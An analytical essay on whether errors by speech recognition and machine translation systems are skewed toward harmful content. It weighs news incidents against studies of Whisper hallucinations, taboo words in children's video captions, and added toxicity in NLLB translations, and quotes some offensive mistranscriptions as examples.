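The count of harmful errors can be too high even when the baseline is right. The easiest way to find such errors is to search the output for taboo words. This finds every case where "corn" became "porn" but misses the reverse, because the taboo word is no longer in the output. Searching only the output can therefore show that a system adds taboo words, but not whether it adds them more often than it removes them. Searching the correct transcripts as well would reveal the removals.

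Broad definitions of harm, like the one Koenecke and colleagues used for violence, can also make errors look skewed toward harm if researchers don't apply them to the baseline too. Applying them to both avoids this problem, since both shares go up. But sometimes coders read the errors closely, looking for harm, while the baseline comes from a simple word list. Suppose 2% of the errors and 2% of ordinary sentences are truly harmful. The coders find all the harmful errors but also wrongly mark 5% of the harmless ones, so they report 6.9%. If the word list gives 2% for ordinary sentences, the ratio is almost 3.5, although there is no skew.

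One remedy is to mix errors with correct passages and have coders rate them all without knowing which are which. This is hard when the errors are obviously garbled, but invented sentences are often fluent enough to pass as correct.

Outside research, people count the errors they happen to notice. One of the clearest examples is a voicemail that a car dealer left for a woman in Scotland in March 2025, inviting her to an event between the sixth and tenth of March. Apple's transcription had the caller asking whether she had "been able to have sex" and then calling her a "piece of" something the BBC blanked out. The BBC's *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail* prints the transcript alongside the real message and suggests that "sex" may have been "sixth".

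Even in this transcript, which made the news because it was offensive, inoffensive errors far outnumber offensive ones. Most of its slightly more than 60 words are wrong, but only two are rude. The other wrong words make harmless nonsense like "line over line trail of you". The transcript also leaves out the dates of the event, which the customer needed, but that error alone would probably not have made the news.

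Social workers' experience is similar. For research on transcription tools that 85 local authorities use in social care, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, consulted 39 social workers, according to the British charity CARE (2026). One said a tool had indicated suicidal thoughts in a client who had never mentioned any, according to BASW, the British Association of Social Workers. Another said the transcripts often included "gibberish". The invented suicidal thoughts are a much more serious error and deserve the attention, since they could have ended up in the client's record. But the only information about frequency in the two accounts is the word "often", which refers to the gibberish.

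People are also more likely to remember and repeat shocking errors. Someone who has seen a hundred bad captions will probably remember the obscene one, and people tend to pass on threatening details when they retell a story. The errors that reach journalists have therefore already been selected several times for being shocking.

### Incidents in the news

In February 2025, iPhone owners posted videos in which they said "racist" and the phone's dictation feature wrote "Trump" before correcting itself. Apple said its speech recognition models might show words with some phonetic overlap, and that other words with an "r" also triggered the bug, as AP (2025) reported. Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology at the University of Edinburgh, called this explanation "just not plausible", according to 21st Century Chronicle. He thought it more likely that someone had altered the underlying software,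 in which case the error did not come from what a model learned.

Other evidence supports Apple at least in part. Gizmodo cites tests by the magazine *Variety* in which "ramp", "rhubarb", "rhythmic" and "ruffles" also produced "Trump". Wehner (2025), in *Apple iPhone's voice-to-text feature periodically shows 'Trump' when user says 'racist'*, adds that a spoken "racist" sometimes came out as "Reinhold" or "you". Those errors are part of the same fault, but a video of them probably wouldn't have gone viral. The case is also an odd example of added harm, because the charged word was in the speech and the software replaced it with a politician's name. The pairing of the two words made it news, and a count of harmful words in the output would miss that.

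Apple had already had trouble with a feature that used AI to shorten news alerts. In December 2024 it sent some iPhone owners a false notification, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The programmer Willison (2024) noted that the feature had also turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, into "Netanyahu arrested". Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. In a statement included in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the company promised improvements but did not say what had caused the errors.

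Both mistakes made the news more dramatic, but the original headlines were about a killing and an arrest warrant, so a random mix-up of their parts could easily produce a shooting or an arrest. The right baseline is the share of plausible errors in such headlines that would involve violent or dramatic events, and in crime news that share must be high. The notification about Mangione also summarized stories about South Korea's president and the fall of Syria's government. Class FM's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* notes that those summaries were accurate.

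Meta's translation software made a similar mistake in July 2025. Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada paying his respects to an actress who had died. Orie reports in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death* that the English translation on Instagram said Siddaramaiah himself had "passed away". Meta apologized and said it had fixed the problem, but explained little. The original post was about a death, and the software attached that death to the wrong person. A study that checked only for violent or deadly content absent from the original would miss this error.

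Siddaramaiah complained more broadly that Meta's translations from Kannada were "often inaccurate", and his government asked the company to suspend them, according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025). If he was right, there were many other bad translations, and the mistranslation that made international news was one that announced a death.

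In February 2026, Google sent a news alert that spelled out a racial slur. The alert linked to an article about an awards ceremony where a campaigner with Tourette's syndrome had involuntarily shouted the word. TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for 'Sinners' News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026) reports that Google apologized and said AI was not involved. The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word* reports that the first site to call the alert "AI-generated" later added a clarification. It also gives Google's fuller explanation, which was that its system had replaced a euphemism with the slur and its filters had failed to catch it.

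The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless lists the incident as an AI failure in its public database of AI incidents, which it collects from the news. The entry, *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that attributes the alert to AI. Databases like this one are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they depend on what the press chooses to cover and sometimes on its earliest reports. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection, bases its entry for the Scottish voicemail on a single report.

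P(harmful | error) is the number of harmful errors divided by the number of all errors. None of these cases includes the total number of errors, and a list of incidents contains an unknown fraction of the harmful errors and almost none of the others. Nobody outside Apple knows how many words its dictation feature got wrong in February 2025. The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologises For Racial N-Word News Alert In BAFTA Controversy Coverage* (2026) says that even the number of people who received Google's alert is unknown.

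A list of reported errors can greatly overstate the share that are harmful if people report harmful errors more readily than harmless ones. The odds that a reported error is harmful equal the odds among all errors multiplied by how many times as likely harmful errors are to be reported. Suppose 1% of errors are harmful, so the odds are 1 to 99, and people report harmful errors 100 times as readily as harmless ones. The odds among reported errors are then 100 to 99, so about half of them would be harmful. If people report harmful errors 1,000 times as readily, the share would be 91%.

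Some collections of errors are openly selected for shock value. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, opens with a case from 2017, when Facebook's software translated a Palestinian construction worker's caption meaning "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested and questioned him, and Facebook apologized and acknowledged the error. The translation clearly added violence that was not in the source, and the arrest shows how much harm such an error can do.

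Two other stories in the same post involve mild wording. American police officers used Google Translate to ask Spanish-speaking drivers for permission to search their belongings. In one case, it translated "Can I search the car?" into Spanish that meant something closer to "Can I find the car?" Courts threw out the evidence in both cases because the drivers had not properly consented. An error can have serious consequences without containing harmful content, and a study of skew toward violence or profanity would count these two as harmless.

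Companies could supply the missing denominator, the total number of errors, without publishing anyone's messages. They would have people transcribe a random sample of recordings, with the speakers' permission, and then classify every error the software made, including the harmless ones.

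## Speech recognition: invented passages and misheard words

The best-known count of harmful inventions in transcripts comes from Koenecke and colleagues. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group. The speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of roughly a sentence each and ran each through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

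The researchers compared the two runs to find inventions without reading all 26,280 transcripts. Invented text tended to change between runs, while real speech came out much the same. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter." In April, Whisper followed this with a line about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May with one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers hand-checked segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and ran longer than the actual speech. They confirmed inventions in 187 segments (1.4%) and 312 transcripts.

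They then sorted the inventions into nine kinds of harm, in three groups:

| Group | Share of the 312 | What it includes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19% | Physical violence or death, sexual innuendo, demographic stereotypes | "a smelly old ol' head on top of a socked, blood-soaked stroller" |
| False associations | 13% | Made-up names, places, relationships and health conditions | "That's my daughter." |
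| False authority | 8% | Phrases typical of video hosts or newscasters, thanks to viewers, website links | "Thank you for watching!" |

Some transcripts belong to more than one group, so 38% had at least one kind of harm. The share with violent or abusive text is smaller, because only the violence group resembles salient harmful content, and even some of its members are borderline. When a speaker described a family waving from a truck, Whisper added "That was pretty, extremely barbaric", which the researchers classed as a demographic stereotype. Other cases are clear, such as when Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and several killings to a description of a boy with an umbrella. The violence group contains about 59 transcripts, or one in 440 of all those the service produced.

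The study gives no baseline for any of these shares. The baseline for false associations must be high, because people telling their life stories constantly mention relatives, places and illnesses. The baseline for violence is harder to guess. The interviews are mostly tame, but in one picture story a father gets stuck in a tree and someone calls the fire department. The researchers published their transcripts and labels, so others could work out a baseline by applying the same nine categories to correctly transcribed sentences of similar length.

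Comparing runs also missed inventions that Whisper produced identically both times, as Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge. A stock phrase like "Thank you for watching!" is probably more likely to repeat word for word than a strange story about a knife. If so, the 312 transcripts contain too few stock phrases, and less than 19% of all Whisper's inventions in these interviews were violent.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The researchers suspected that pauses were a cause. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no clear speech, compared with 15% for the control group. In their statistical model, a difference of that size raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, while ten extra words raise them by about 75%. So pauses seem to matter, but they are far from the whole explanation.

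When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance can't explain a drop that large, because 125 of the segments had failed in both earlier runs. Koenecke and colleagues credit an update to Whisper. They also found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the test favored the other services because it used only segments on which Whisper had failed, and those services could still invent text on other recordings.

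### Recordings with no speech

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested the large-v3 version of Whisper on 301,317 clips of animals, machines, weather, static and silence, after removing everything that might contain a voice. The correct transcript was always empty, but Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of the clips.

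Most of the invented text was repetitive and dull. "Thank you" made up about 25% of the inventions and "thanks for watching" about 10%. The ten most common outputs accounted for over half. Other common ones were "oh my god", "meow" and a credit for a volunteer subtitling community. Whisper also produced offensive text, including an obscene threat that begins "listen up", but the researchers didn't count how often it did so.

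About a third of the inventions (39,961 of 121,378) appeared only once, and their harmful share is unknown. Assuming the repeated ones are harmless, violence would make up about 6% of all inventions if 19% of the one-off outputs were violent, as in the interviews, but about 0.3% if 1% were. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, combined Barański and colleagues' list with three others and describes the phrases that occurred only once as mostly raw fragments, such as a garbled remark about a vehicle's mileage. Barański and colleagues have published their list, so anyone with a definition of harm could estimate the harmful share by reading a random sample.

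The sound in a clip has only limited influence on what Whisper writes. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to different lengths, Whisper's output matched its output for the original clip in only 18% to 31% of cases. Some invented text does reflect the sound, though. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports barking transcribed as "dog, dog, dog" and a car horn transcribed as "the train is coming up". Neither study reports whether alarming sounds, such as gunshots or screams, lead to alarming text.

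How often Whisper invents text over noise depends heavily on the test, so a single "hallucination rate" means little without the settings. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 89.9% of clips from the FSD50K sound library, while the projection paper reports text for 21.4% of a larger selection from the same library. Whisper has a built-in filter that discards output when the model rates a clip as probably containing no speech. The projection paper left this filter on, and its absence from Zolkepli's test would explain much of the gap.

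### Why one study found so much more harm

The contrast between the interviews and the speechless clips depends partly on how harm is defined. The interview study counts "thanks for watching" as harmful because it makes the speaker sound like a video host. Phrases that thank people for watching make up about 13% of the inventions that Barański and colleagues collected. If coders also counted a bare "thank you", the total would rise to 37.7%, almost the same as the 38% in the interview study, even though none of these phrases is violent.

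The definition doesn't explain the violence, which more likely arose because Whisper was continuing a story. In the interviews, the model had usually just transcribed a sentence of real speech, and each new token depends partly on the text so far. A sentence about bread and butter led to a recipe, one about Cinderella's dress led to more about the dress, and one about a rescuer on the way led to a worker who "sustained critical shock". A recording of an engine contains no story to continue, so the model writes text it has learned to associate with the absence of speech.

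One could test this explanation by asking a text-only language model to continue the same sentences. If about 19% of its continuations fell into the violence group, the stories themselves would explain Whisper's share. If only 5% did, Whisper or its training would be the more likely cause.

The two studies also collected different kinds of inventions. One compared repeated runs, which favors invented text that changes between runs, while the other tested clips without speech, which catches every invention, including the same "thank you" thousands of times. The 19% is therefore best read as an estimate for cases where Whisper continues an interview after a real sentence and writes something different each time. Applying it to all of Whisper's inventions would considerably exaggerate how often they are violent.

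### What makes Whisper invent text

Barański and colleagues also tested what triggers invented passages in recordings of real speech. They took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed perfectly and added noise before the speech, after it, or both. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the files with one second of added noise and in 44.5% with 30 seconds. Their detector recognizes only loops and a list of frequent stock phrases, so it would miss a one-off story about a murder.

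The researchers detected more hallucinations when they widened the beam search. With a beam of one, where Whisper takes the most likely next token each time, they detected hallucinations in 19.5% of the files. With a beam of five, they detected them in 28.2%, and the proportion of these that contained a listed stock phrase rose from 25% to 53%. A wider search gets closer to the model's most probable complete text, so Whisper probably assigns high probability to the stock phrases when the audio contains no speech, rather than producing them because the search is too narrow. This fits the Bayesian account, but only for phrases like "thanks for watching".

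In the most informative test, the researchers used a separate program to find the stretches that contained speech and gave Whisper only those. Detected hallucinations fell from 21.3% of files to 0.2%, and the word error rate fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. The rate can exceed 100% because invented words may outnumber spoken ones. The speech and the model were the same in both conditions, so the speechless audio must have caused nearly all of the detected hallucinations. Users who cut out speechless audio will probably see fewer hallucinations of every kind, though the result doesn't explain why some are violent.

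The projection paper compares Whisper's internal activity on noises that led to invented text with its activity on noises that it correctly left blank. The two differ mostly in a few patterns of activity in one layer of the decoder. The researchers subtract these patterns whenever Whisper's own estimate indicates that a clip probably contains no speech. They derived the patterns from one collection of sounds, but the correction reduced large-v3's hallucination rate on clips from a different collection from 76.1% to 2.7%. This suggests that different kinds of noise lead to invented text through the same failure. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) made a similar correction in the part of Whisper that processes the sound, and reduced the rate from 86.9% to 27.3%.

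These corrections can also suppress real speech. With the projection method, large-v3 misclassified 2.9% of clear recordings of people reading aloud as containing no speech, up from 0.04% without it. Zolkepli also found that, across five versions of Whisper, those that produced less text from noise missed more speech. The version that produced the least was trained on noise clips with empty transcripts, and it recovered 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3.

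Zolkepli retrained large-v3 to distinguish speechless audio from recordings in which someone actually says a phrase like "thank you for watching". He trained 33 matched pairs of models. Both models in each pair learned from noises with empty transcripts, but one also learned from synthetic recordings of voices saying such phrases. The extra recordings reduced the text written over real speechless audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words over 2% of silent clips, down from 62% for the original, and missed fewer spoken phrases.

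None of these papers on reducing hallucinations reports how much of the invented text was harmful before or after its method was applied. The methods might remove rare violent inventions along with the stock phrases, or they might remove the stock phrases and leave the violent inventions.

### Taboo words in children's captions

Invented passages and misheard words can have different causes. Frieske and Shi added noise to audiobook recordings and transcribed them with several small speech models, some of which they had trained on partly mismatched transcripts. The models most prone to inventing text did so more often when a burst of noise came before the speech. Noise throughout the recording mainly caused sound-alike errors. Cutting out silence therefore can't be expected to help with misheard words.

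The main evidence on harmful mishearings comes from Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*. They collected about 7,000 videos from popular children's channels on YouTube (the paper gives the total as both 7,103 and 7,013) and examined transcripts of each from YouTube's captioning system and Amazon's transcription service. The errors included "crab" transcribed as "crap", "brave" as "rape", and a toy's beach towel as a "bitch towel".

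The researchers searched the transcripts for 1,301 taboo words. They combined a public list of offensive words with 76 taboo words that a field study had recorded from children, then removed any that occur at least five times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films suitable for all ages. The resulting list still included words with innocent uses, such as "ho" in Santa Claus's "ho ho ho". So they picked 16 words that are inappropriate in any context, and found that nearly one video in ten had a transcript containing at least one of them.

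Two annotators listened to a random sample of 100 passages whose captions contained any of five of the strongest taboo words. They heard none of those words in the audio, so almost all appearances of these words in the captions were errors. Amazon's system also assigns each word a confidence score, and many of the taboo words scored high. A filter that removed only low-confidence words would leave those in the captions.

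The "one in ten" figure comes almost entirely from one of the two services. Adding up the study's counts for each channel gives these totals:

| | YouTube captions | Amazon transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with any of the 1,301 words | 2,768 | 3,672 |
| Count of the 16 strongest words | 57 | 813 |

Amazon's transcripts were 1.3 times as likely as YouTube's to contain something from the long list, but they had 14 times as many of the strongest words. Both services transcribed the same videos, so the audio can't explain the difference. Amazon being less accurate overall can't easily explain it either, because that should have widened the gap on the long list too. YouTube's system may have learned to avoid strong language, or a filter may have removed it afterwards. Either way, the rate at which captions add obscenities depends heavily on the system's design.

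The study doesn't report the total number of errors, so the share that added taboo words is unknown, but it was probably small. As a quality check, the researchers measured what percentage of the distinct words in a video's two transcripts appeared the same number of times in both. It was above 50% for only about 42% of the videos. With that much disagreement, the two services must have made a great many errors, and most surely involved ordinary words. In the recordings of young British men that Harrington and colleagues studied, 41% of substitutions affected function words such as "us" and "you", and another 10% affected hesitations and similar fillers.

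### Were the systems expecting taboo words?

Ramesh and colleagues tried to correct the captions with language models, and their method also happened to test which words such models rate as likely. They hid the taboo word in each passage, listed words with similar spelling or sound, and had a model choose the one that fitted best. For "I love to eat ___ and lobster for dinner", the options might be "crab", "crap" and "craft". The best combination, the Megatron model with similarity of spelling, recovered the spoken word in 25% of Amazon's errors and 28% of YouTube's.

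The language models sometimes ranked the taboo word higher, as when BERT ranked "porn" above "corn" after "I love". Taboo words made up 15% of Megatron's top choices for Amazon's errors and 17% for YouTube's. The researchers suggest that these models, like the speech systems, may have learned from text meant largely for adults.

These figures support a weaker conclusion than the "porn" example does. In about five cases out of six, Megatron predicted a harmless word, although often the wrong one. If the speech systems would make similar predictions, the surrounding words explain only a minority of the errors, and most must have come from something else, such as unclear sound or a general tendency toward common adult words. The clips the researchers examined included background music, songs, baby talk, children's speech and non-native accents, all of which make words harder to recognize. The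 comparison is rough, because nobody outside Google and Amazon knows what their systems would predict from the surrounding words.

### Taboo words that vanish

The children's video study didn't measure how often the systems turned taboo words into harmless ones, and hardly could have, since such videos contain so few taboo words. It shows that the transcripts contained far more taboo words than the videos, but not that either system was more likely to turn "crab" into "crap" than "crap" into "crab".

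An experiment on harmful speech comes somewhat closer to testing the reverse. For *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o write dialogues containing various kinds of unsafe content, then turned them into synthetic speech. When they transcribed the unsafe parts with two versions of Whisper, both had noticeably higher word error rates for speech about self-harm than for most other categories. The researchers suspect that the wording is harder to recognize. But word error rates don't show what the wrong words were, so the errors may have softened the speech, made it more disturbing or just garbled it.

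Profanity masking complicates any count of words misheard as profanity. Many transcription services offer a setting that replaces listed words with asterisks or blanks. The setting hides an obscenity whether someone said it or the system misheard a word such as "fluffy". Masking keeps a child from reading the word, but a parent who sees asterisks may conclude that the cartoon contained swearing. In a police interview, masking would remove part of what a suspect said.

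Researchers measuring skew need the unmasked output, because a search for taboo words in masked transcripts would find almost nothing and could lead them to conclude that the system never adds such words.

### Speech recognition in 2026

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations (Fortune, 2024), and its later models invent less. Salama (2025) reports in *Updates for developers building with voice* that a model from December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than version 2 of Whisper in OpenAI's own tests with noise and silence. The company now recommends a newer system, gpt-transcribe, and its documentation says that OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper will shut down on February 26, 2027. Anyone can still run Whisper on their own computer, and Zolkepli puts downloads of its large-v3 version at about 4.6 million a month, roughly eight times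 those of its nearest open rival.

Speech recognition systems from developers other than OpenAI also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested systems it lists as Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR on noise that should have produced no text. They produced text for 25% to 29% of the files. The paper's own model, trained to recognize when a signal is too uncertain to transcribe, did so for 4.5%.

Some current systems leave out words instead of inventing them. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of live dictation, four systems left out between 26% and 32% of whispered words, while the others left out at most 3%. For Qwen, one of the four, most of the loss came from a separate program that decides when someone is speaking. Making that program less strict reduced missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. Such programs are a standard defense against invented text, but a company that sets one too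 strictly may prevent false threats and miss real ones, since people sometimes whisper because they are afraid or in danger.

Errors on ordinary speech have become rare. The Decoder reports a word error rate of 2.3% for the leading system, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, in one independent ranking. That would still mean about 230 errors in 10,000 words. The ranking doesn't show whether the remaining errors are more or less harmful than the ones newer models have eliminated.

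Users can also introduce bias. Many systems accept a description of the recording or a list of words to expect, which helps with names and technical terms. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that such a prompt often makes Whisper add words that nobody said. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-transcribe advises users to check that their keywords don't cause "unspoken terms to appear". If a detective lists "gun" as a keyword for an interview in which a witness mumbles something about gum, the more alarming transcript becomes more likely, even if the model was neutral without the list.

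In medicine, most of the harmful errors that researchers find aren't salient harmful content, though some, such as a wrong allergy, can kill someone. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, so they summarize as well as transcribe. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The errors were concentrated in allergies and medication, invented patient identities and, for some telephone calls, physical examinations that could not have taken place.

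The study also measured how much its results depended on the reviewers' instructions. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, and AI reviewers, including that same model, checked them. In a sample of these errors, 9.3% passed review when the reviewers were told to reject any that were reasonably open to dispute, and 79.0% passed when the instruction was lenient and everything else was unchanged. Human coders may be more consistent, but a difference this large is a reason to be cautious about any single percentage of "harmful" errors, including the 38% for Whisper.

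## Translation: toxic words added and toxic words removed

Researchers have searched translations for harmful errors on a far larger scale than transcripts. For *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, a team from Meta and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya had a program translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. That makes almost 78 million translations, which the team searched for toxic words. The program was NLLB, a model that Meta released in 2022 to translate between 200 languages. (The initials stand for No Language Left Behind.)

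Added toxicity (toxicity that the source doesn't contain) comes from either a wrong word choice or hallucination. NLLB chose the wrong word when it translated "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into Catalan and rendered "gangly" as "malparit", meaning "bastard". The French translation of "I love being chubby" contains a hallucination. It translates "chubby" as "grosse" but then adds "chatte", a vulgar word for the female genitals that corresponds to nothing in the English.

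### Counting with word lists

A program flags a translation if any entry from that language's toxicity list appears in it between spaces or punctuation marks, so "bass" isn't flagged for containing "ass". Anyone can see why the program flagged a sentence, and the method works in languages that have no trained toxicity classifier.

It also miscounts because some entries are toxic only in certain contexts ("prick" can also mean to pierce with a needle) and because lists often lack some forms of a word, such as the plural. The researchers left out 27 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Thai, because the program couldn't reliably separate words in them.

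The researchers also removed languages with an apparent rate of added toxicity above 5%, because they took such a rate as a sign of a faulty word list. The upper end of the study's headline range, 0% to 5%, therefore reflects their cutoff rather than a measured maximum.

To check the lists, native speakers read every flagged translation in eight of the output languages. They did the same for NLLB's translations of about 1,000 ordinary sentences from FLORES-200, a standard test set for translation programs.

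| Output language | Flagged, main test | Confirmed toxic, main test | Confirmed toxic, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 4 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 0 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 0 |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0 |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | 1 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lists did well in most of these languages, but more than a third of the Persian flags and more than half of the simplified Chinese ones were false alarms.

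It is harder to estimate how many toxic words the program missed. The native speakers read up to 300 unflagged translations per language, chosen from the kinds of sentence most likely to go wrong, and looked for variants of listed words. In French they found 8 in 276, or 2.9%, whereas the program had flagged only 0.2% of all the French translations. If it missed toxic words at even a tenth of the 2.9% rate across the whole collection, it missed about 1,400 toxic translations, more than it found. The readers were told to ignore toxic words unrelated to the list, so the check doesn't measure how many of those there were.

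### Where the toxic words appeared

On average, 0.36% of translations contained a listed word, and the rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. Six languages had rates above 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. All except Indonesian and Tswana are low-resource languages, which here means that no more than a million translated sentence pairs are publicly available.

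Across languages, the rate at which NLLB added toxicity had almost no correlation with the quality of its translations (−0.06). Differences between the languages' word lists could be hiding a relationship, since a longer list catches more toxic words. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that toxic errors are a fixed share of all errors.

Each sentence came from a template that combines a frame such as "I am a ___" with a noun such as "parent" and one of nearly 600 descriptors, such as "disabled". The descriptors fall into 13 categories, including ability, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Added toxicity was most common for nonsense words (3.0% of translations), followed by sexual orientation (1.5%), gender and sex (0.7%) and ability (0.4%).

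### Do sentences about groups invite slurs?

A translation program has more opportunity to write a slur when a sentence names a group than when it describes the weather. NLLB sometimes translated "queer" into Spanish as "marica", a slur for a gay man that is related in meaning but much more offensive. A language may have several words for a group, most of them insulting, so the baseline chance that a wrong choice will be an insult is high.

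Some of the templates are also hostile before translation. The frames most likely to produce a toxic translation were "I think ___ are the worst" and "I hate ___", with the name of a group in the gap. Neither contains a listed word, so the method counts the English as clean. A slur in the translation makes the sentence worse, but many people would also expect one after "I hate". Context may therefore explain much of the added toxicity, just as "I love" makes "porn" more likely than "corn".

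The nonsense words suggest that group names don't explain everything. Words such as "blicket", "coodle" and "tulver" refer to no group, yet the nonsense words had twice the rate of the sexual orientation terms. A made-up word gives a model hardly any source evidence, so its translation should mostly reflect the words to which the model assigns high probability in that position. Judging whether 3% is high would require knowing how often people choose a listed word to fill the gap in "I'm a ___ grandparent".

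Even this test is imperfect, because several of the "nonsense" words exist. "Doff" resembles "dof", South African slang for "stupid", and produced exceptionally many toxic translations in the full-size model but not in a smaller version. The researchers suggest that the full-size model was better at inferring the slang word from a misspelling. If so, the toxic translations were reasonable interpretations of the source.

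The templates also repeat each descriptor in about 780 sentences, so one badly translated word can add hundreds of cases to the total. In French, "queer" alone accounts for 218 of the 897 toxic mistranslations that the native speaker confirmed.

Ordinary text produced much less added toxicity than the templates did. In the eight languages with a human check, reviewers confirmed about 0.35% of the template translations as toxic, compared with five of some 8,000 translations of ordinary sentences, or 0.06%. Five cases are too few for a precise comparison, and four of them are in Kinyarwanda. But people who use NLLB to read a news article can expect a rate closer to 0.06% than to 0.35%.

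### How much the source contributed

The researchers also tried to find out why the toxic words appeared. They used ALTI+, which, like Voita and colleagues' method, estimates how much of the influence on each translated word came from the source text and how much came from the words already written. The source text's share is called the source contribution. A low value suggests hallucination, because the model was mostly continuing its own text.

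In 84% of the languages with added toxicity, the median source contribution differed between toxic and non-toxic translations of descriptors by more than chance would explain. But the differences were tiny. On average, the source contributed 40.1% to toxic translations and 40.7% to non-toxic ones, so this is not strong evidence that toxic words come from hallucination.

Both findings can be true because each language had hundreds of thousands of sentences, enough for a statistical test to detect very small differences. The test also checked only whether the medians differed, not which was lower. When the researchers tested for direction, they found that toxic words were more likely to have a low source contribution in 59% of languages.

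The study counted a source contribution below 40% as low. By that standard, 54% of the toxic words look like hallucinations, but so do 45% of the non-toxic ones, because the cutoff is close to the average for all words. These shares imply that a word below the cutoff was about 1.4 times as likely to be toxic as a word above it. The study's appendix says that low source contribution "may play some small role".

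The researchers strengthened the signal somewhat by also measuring how much the translation of each descriptor changed when only the noun changed. A model that has learned what "gangly" means should translate it in much the same way before "child" as before "uncle". Where translations were unstable and source contribution was low, 0.60% contained a toxic word in place of the descriptor, twice the overall rate of 0.30%. But these cases included only 22% of the toxic translations. Many of the others were probably ordinary mistranslations, in which the model used the source but gave the wrong equivalent for the word.

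### Toxic hallucinations in low-resource languages

Hallucinated translations are a clearer case of harmful text with no basis in the source, at least in some languages. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues studied M2M-100, a family of models that translate between 100 languages, and a smaller model derived from it. They had the models translate Wikipedia text between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. To find hallucinations, they looked for translations that depended extremely little on the source text or contained repeated phrases.

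The largest model hallucinated in an average of 11.2% of its translations to and from low-resource languages. A few languages with very high rates raised that average, and the median was 2.2%. The average was 0.03% for languages with a moderate amount of training text and zero for those with the most.

Toxic text appeared mainly in translations out of English and almost only in low-resource languages. In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained a word from the toxicity list. The source texts were encyclopedia articles, which contain very little profanity, so this is a large skew.

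The figure is a share of hallucinations, though, not of all Tamil translations. The toxic hallucinations were very similar to one another, and the same ones appeared for different source sentences and in different models, which suggests they came from particular passages in the training data. A model that writes the same obscene sentence for 50 different inputs adds 50 to the count, and each repeat of "thank you" in Whisper's transcripts of noise was counted in the same way. The Tamil share may therefore reflect a few stock sentences rather than a general tendency toward obscenity.

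The word list is another reason for caution, because *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* excluded Tamil, among other languages, over problems with separating words. But the repetition that Guerreiro and colleagues observed makes it unlikely that most of the matches were accidental. They also found that larger models didn't necessarily produce fewer toxic hallucinations.

### Added toxicity in newer systems

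Developers soon found ways to reduce added toxicity. ReSeTOX, a method from 2023, checks a translation for added toxic words and, if it finds any, adjusts the model's internal weighting and searches for another translation. It reduced added toxicity by 57% across 164 languages while keeping 99.5% of translation quality. SeamlessM4T, a Meta model from the same year that translates speech and text, added up to 63% less toxicity than the best earlier systems.

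LLMs now do much of the work that NLLB and M2M-100 were built for. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), another Meta project, compared two LLM translators with two conventional ones in 207 languages. It replaces word lists with a classifier that gives every text a toxicity score, and calculates a difference:

added toxicity = score of translation − score of source

The researchers first corrected the scores for the classifier's tendency to rate some languages as more toxic than others. They then flagged a translation if the difference was unusually large and the classifier gave the translation at least a 20% chance of being toxic.

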